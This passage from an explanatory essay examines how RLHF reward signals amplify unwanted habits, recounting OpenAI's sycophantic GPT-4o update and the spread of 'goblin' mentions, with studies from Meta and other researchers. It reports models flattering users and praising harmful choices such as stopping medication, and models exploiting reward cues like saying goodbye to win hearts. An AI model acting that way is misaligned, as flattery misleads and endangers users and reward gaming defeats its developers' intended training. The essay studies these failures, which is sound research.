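### An experiment that would separate the explanations

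None of the studies described here both follows human raters through several rounds and tests whether their ratings changed because the answers became harder to judge or because their standard moved. The Anthropic and Meta programmes come closest to repeating the full cycle of training and rating, since both collected new labels on answers from newly trained models, but they changed the prompts, raters and models at the same time.

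A suitable experiment would compare raters who had labelled every round with raters new to the project. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers, with some pairs from the original model and others from the latest policy. The researchers would also check the answers for accuracy and measure their length and how much they agree with the user.

If training had mainly made errors more convincing, veterans and newcomers would both do worse on the new answers and about equally well on the old ones. If exposure had shifted the veterans' standard, they would choose differently from the newcomers on identical pairs and label old pairs differently than they had the first time. The direction of that difference would indicate whether they now wanted more of the cue or had tired of it. The researchers would also need to vary, or at least record, the raters' workload to examine strain.

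Newcomers are an imperfect comparison group, however, because many people now use chatbots outside work, and earlier models may already have shaped their expectations. Veterans who stay for many rounds may also differ from those who leave. The researchers could reduce this second problem by randomly assigning volunteers to label either the original model's answers or each new policy's answers for several weeks, then giving everyone the same final set of pairs.

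Meta may already have some of the necessary data. To check for regressions, its researchers used both the previous and the new model when collecting the next round of comparisons, so later annotators still judged answers from older versions. Labels on similar prompts from successive weeks, with annotator identifiers, would show whether the same people's preference for longer answers changed as the answers got longer.

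## Two training incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits that its chat models acquired in training. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. From late 2025 to the spring of 2026, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. The product already had 500 million weekly users in 2025, a far larger scale than that of any experiment described so far. However, OpenAI inferred the causes afterwards and published no controlled comparison for either case.

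### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a chat model. The company takes a pretrained model, trains it to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

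The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made it worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

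A new signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the old one. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the primary signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. With an optimisation strength of β = 10, training would divide the odds of flattery by about 55 in the first case and multiply them by about 7 in the second. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

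Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate before launch, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched the update.

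The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked, so any tendency of users to overrate agreement would affect both. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that people do overrate it, published by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in 2026. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

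OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

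In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy and let more users test models before launch. In the longer account, OpenAI also promised to include sycophancy in its deployment tests, take expert testers more seriously, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials looked good. That last promise addresses the mistaken decision to launch in April. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help only if users eventually tire of flattery or regret acting on it.

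OpenAI did not say whether it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward in either account. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He thought the April update was the first to include an additional reward of this kind. OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used thumbs data to teach its models, so the separate reward signal may have been new even though the data was not.

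### Why a thumbs-up is looser than "better"

Unlike a rater choosing the better of two answers, a user who clicks a thumbs-up has no specific question to answer and no alternative to compare. She may mean that the answer was correct or kind, or that she is glad to have finished. Users also choose whether to click, so the labels come disproportionately from people who are inclined to react and conversations that prompt a reaction.

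Comparisons have another advantage. Suppose the log-odds that a user clicks a thumbs-up are

log(P / (1 − P)) = u + r(x, y)

where u depends on her mood and the subject of the conversation, and r(x, y) is the appeal of answer y to prompt x. If she compares two answers to the same prompt, u is the same for both and cancels out. With a single click it remains, and a reward model may give the answer credit for it. For example, if people planning holidays click more often than people fixing software, the reward model may learn to score a cheerful holiday tone highly.

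*CharacterFlywheel* reports several problems of this kind at Meta. The ratio of positive to negative clicks varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict clicks from the type of use instead of the quality of the answer. Users often didn't click when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but did once they had a concrete answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. After a failed experiment, the developers used such models only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

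Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of raising the weight on a similar signal. Their raters were users of the Meta AI chatbot, who put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the hearts received. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

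| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the original data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. After training, goodbyes increased nearly fourfold. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Answer length hardly changed because the researchers had made sure that the reward model's scores depended little on it. The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%.

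This is amplification within one round. Because only the weight differed, the experiment identifies the cause far better than OpenAI could. It did not measure agreement with false beliefs, but Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and that its high scores often went to empathetic, emotional language. A policy trained hard against it would have earned little extra reward for correcting a user.

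### One update is one round

The April update probably amplified flattery, since users and OpenAI both noticed the change. But OpenAI did not publish how often the model flattered people before or after the update, and it had changed several things at once, so we don't know how much the thumbs data contributed.

The incident can't show compounding, which would require at least one more round in which flattery rose because of the first. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days. People's clicks on the flattering answers could have entered later training data, but OpenAI has not said whether they did. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If the company still has copies of those versions, it could run the same sycophancy test on all of them to see whether flattery was already rising. To find out why, it would also need to know what each version had inherited from the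 one before.

OpenAI's description of its training suggests that a new model could inherit a habit even if each update starts from a pretrained model, because some of the answers it learns to imitate come from existing models. Nothing published links such imitation to the flattery of April 2025, but it became important in the second incident.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After the first incident, OpenAI promised users a choice of default personalities. It later offered one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension through language. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), training for this personality gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

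OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in their investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Without a starting rate, we can't tell from these percentages how common either word was. The company did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

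The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that by then some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in almost every conversation. OpenAI investigated and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that the word was about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy conversations as in others. The system prompt might explain some of that difference on its own, because it asked for playful language.

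### What the 76.2% figure measures

To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with either word, a pattern OpenAI found in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

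The percentage is therefore a share of datasets. The Deep Feed (2026) instead reported that the reward model scored answers with creature words 76.2% more favourably, which is a claim about the size of the difference, something OpenAI's figure does not measure. If the audit had covered 21 datasets, answers with creature words could have scored higher by a hundredth of a point in 16 of them and lower in the other 5, and the result would still be 76.2%. The size matters because, together with the optimisation strength, it determines how far training can move the model.

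The audit also doesn't show that the reward was for the word itself. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward signal was meant to encourage playfulness. In the keyword experiment, "AI" spread because it accompanied good answers, even though the word itself slightly lowered the judge's scores. OpenAI could test for the same effect by replacing the creature words in otherwise unchanged answers and scoring them again.

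OpenAI describes a reward signal designed to encourage a personality, but doesn't explain whether the signal was learned from human comparisons or came from a model applying a written description. The signal also rewarded one particular style, which is a narrower criterion than "better". The incident is good evidence that a reward can favour an unintended cue, but not that people given a vague instruction preferred mentions of goblins.

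### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to conversations with the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words also became more common in conversations without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in each. The rates themselves could still have been far apart. If mentions rose from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it, both would have grown fivefold, but mentions would still be 100 times as common with the prompt.

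The idealised derivation does not cover this spread from one prompt to another. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others, including OpenAI's goblins as one case. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate answers containing the word "goblin". They used one of 15 system prompts in each training run, then tested the resulting model under many prompts.

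How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When trained with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. With a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which sounds close to OpenAI's Nerdy, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed confined to the training prompt. Habits tended to spread more widely when the training prompt put the network in an internal state close to its default one (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

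Earlier training also affected how widely habits spread. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins, first without a system prompt and then under other prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this may simply reflect that the first stage had taught the habit everywhere. But the first stage also made sycophancy that the model learned afterwards spread more widely, with a gap of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. If larger models behave similarly, goblins in a model's general training data could make later training for a single personality more likely to affect all its answers.

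These models learned from examples rather than from a reward, so the experiment doesn't reproduce what happened at OpenAI, but it does suggest a remedy. The researchers trained Qwen under the helpful-assistant prompt while penalizing changes in its answers under the default prompt. Goblins still appeared in 61% of answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, but in only 4.5% under other prompts.

### How answers from one model reach the next

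The habit spread within a training run, which explains why people who had never selected Nerdy saw goblins in the model's answers. It needed another route to reach a new generation of models, and OpenAI describes one. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some containing the rewarded word, and developers reuse such answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitates these examples will use the word more readily.

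OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same pattern, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Creature words were again more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The new model copies these answers directly, so this loop, unlike the one that begins with raters, doesn't need anyone to prefer them again. OpenAI says such answers can also end up in preference data, but the examples it reports were in the supervised data.

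The account documents most of the links in this loop across generations. The reward favoured the words, the words became more common, answers containing them entered the next model's training data, and that model used them even more often. The evidence for the last link is the weakest, because OpenAI has not reported training a version of GPT-5.5 without those answers. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI had found the cause. A model can receive the reward for a personality during training even if it launches without that personality, so the old reward may have contributed directly to the increase.

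OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex that banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction suppressed the words in Codex but did not change what the model had learned.

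### Does a trait grow when models train on their own answers?

Training models on earlier models' answers does not necessarily strengthen a habit. Roe's team, whose DPO results were mentioned earlier in connection with graded traits, also tested imitation. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, hopelessness or a mystical tone they called "bliss", by training it on a few examples. They then had it write new examples, trained the next model on those, and repeated the cycle. They counted a trait as amplified if, in any cycle from the fourth on, its score out of 100 was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

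| Training in each cycle | Starting model | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the last model's answers | Usually the original | Mostly held or faded, with growth in isolated settings |
| Fine-tuning on documents the last model wrote | The original | Grew in 12 of 270 runs, otherwise held or faded |
| DPO that prefers the last model's answers | The last model | Grew strongly for bliss, moderately for contempt for humanity, and very little for harmful advice |
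| DPO that prefers the last model's answers | The original | Mostly did not grow |

Growth under supervised fine-tuning was fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when it was introduced with 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 new answers. With 26 examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated a range of runs that had shown growth, changing only the random seeds after the first model, the growth returned in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the first model, it returned in 1 of 170. Larger samples made the outcome steadier but did not produce growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed at roughly the same level, in some runs for 20 cycles.

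When a trait grew under supervised fine-tuning, the answers usually deteriorated too. Optimistic models ended up repeating lucky emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies. Sycophantic models were more worrying because they stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards.

DPO that continued from the last model produced growth across a much wider range of settings. Optimism grew even when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the original, so the growth did not depend on a fixed point of comparison. Among the runs that restarted each cycle, the trait grew only with an unusually aggressive training schedule and a large batch of data, and even then it rose slightly and stopped rising after the second cycle.

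In the DPO runs, the researchers assumed that people would always prefer the newer model, so the results show what effect such a preference can have, but not whether people have it. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. They suggest that developers who keep updating a model on user feedback should watch for traits that people reward but shouldn't, such as excessive positivity, and limit how many updates build on one another.

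According to OpenAI, reused answers entered GPT-5.5 through supervised fine-tuning, the first method in the table. Roe's results suggest that imitation alone would more likely have kept mentions of goblins steady than increased them. Mentions could have increased if developers selected high-scoring answers for reuse, because those examples would have contained more goblins than the model's typical answers. Reinforcement learning could also have rewarded the word again after the model learned it from the examples.

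Suppose, with invented figures, that a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of answers and that the style reward triples the odds in each generation. If every generation starts at 0.1%, each ends at 0.3%. If imitation passes the habit on in full, three successive generations end at 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.6%. Restarting each generation from a fresh pretrained model prevented growth in Roe's DPO runs, but it would not do so here, because the examples would restore the habit before the reward acted on it.

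The same figures suggest why OpenAI needed both training changes. Removing the reward but keeping the examples would have left the fourth generation at 2.6%, while filtering the examples but keeping the reward would have returned each new model to 0.3%. Since OpenAI made both changes, finding few goblins in a later model's output would not show how much each change had contributed. Outside researchers would also struggle to check whether the habit has gone. Wu and colleagues surveyed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of such verbal habits in the newest models.
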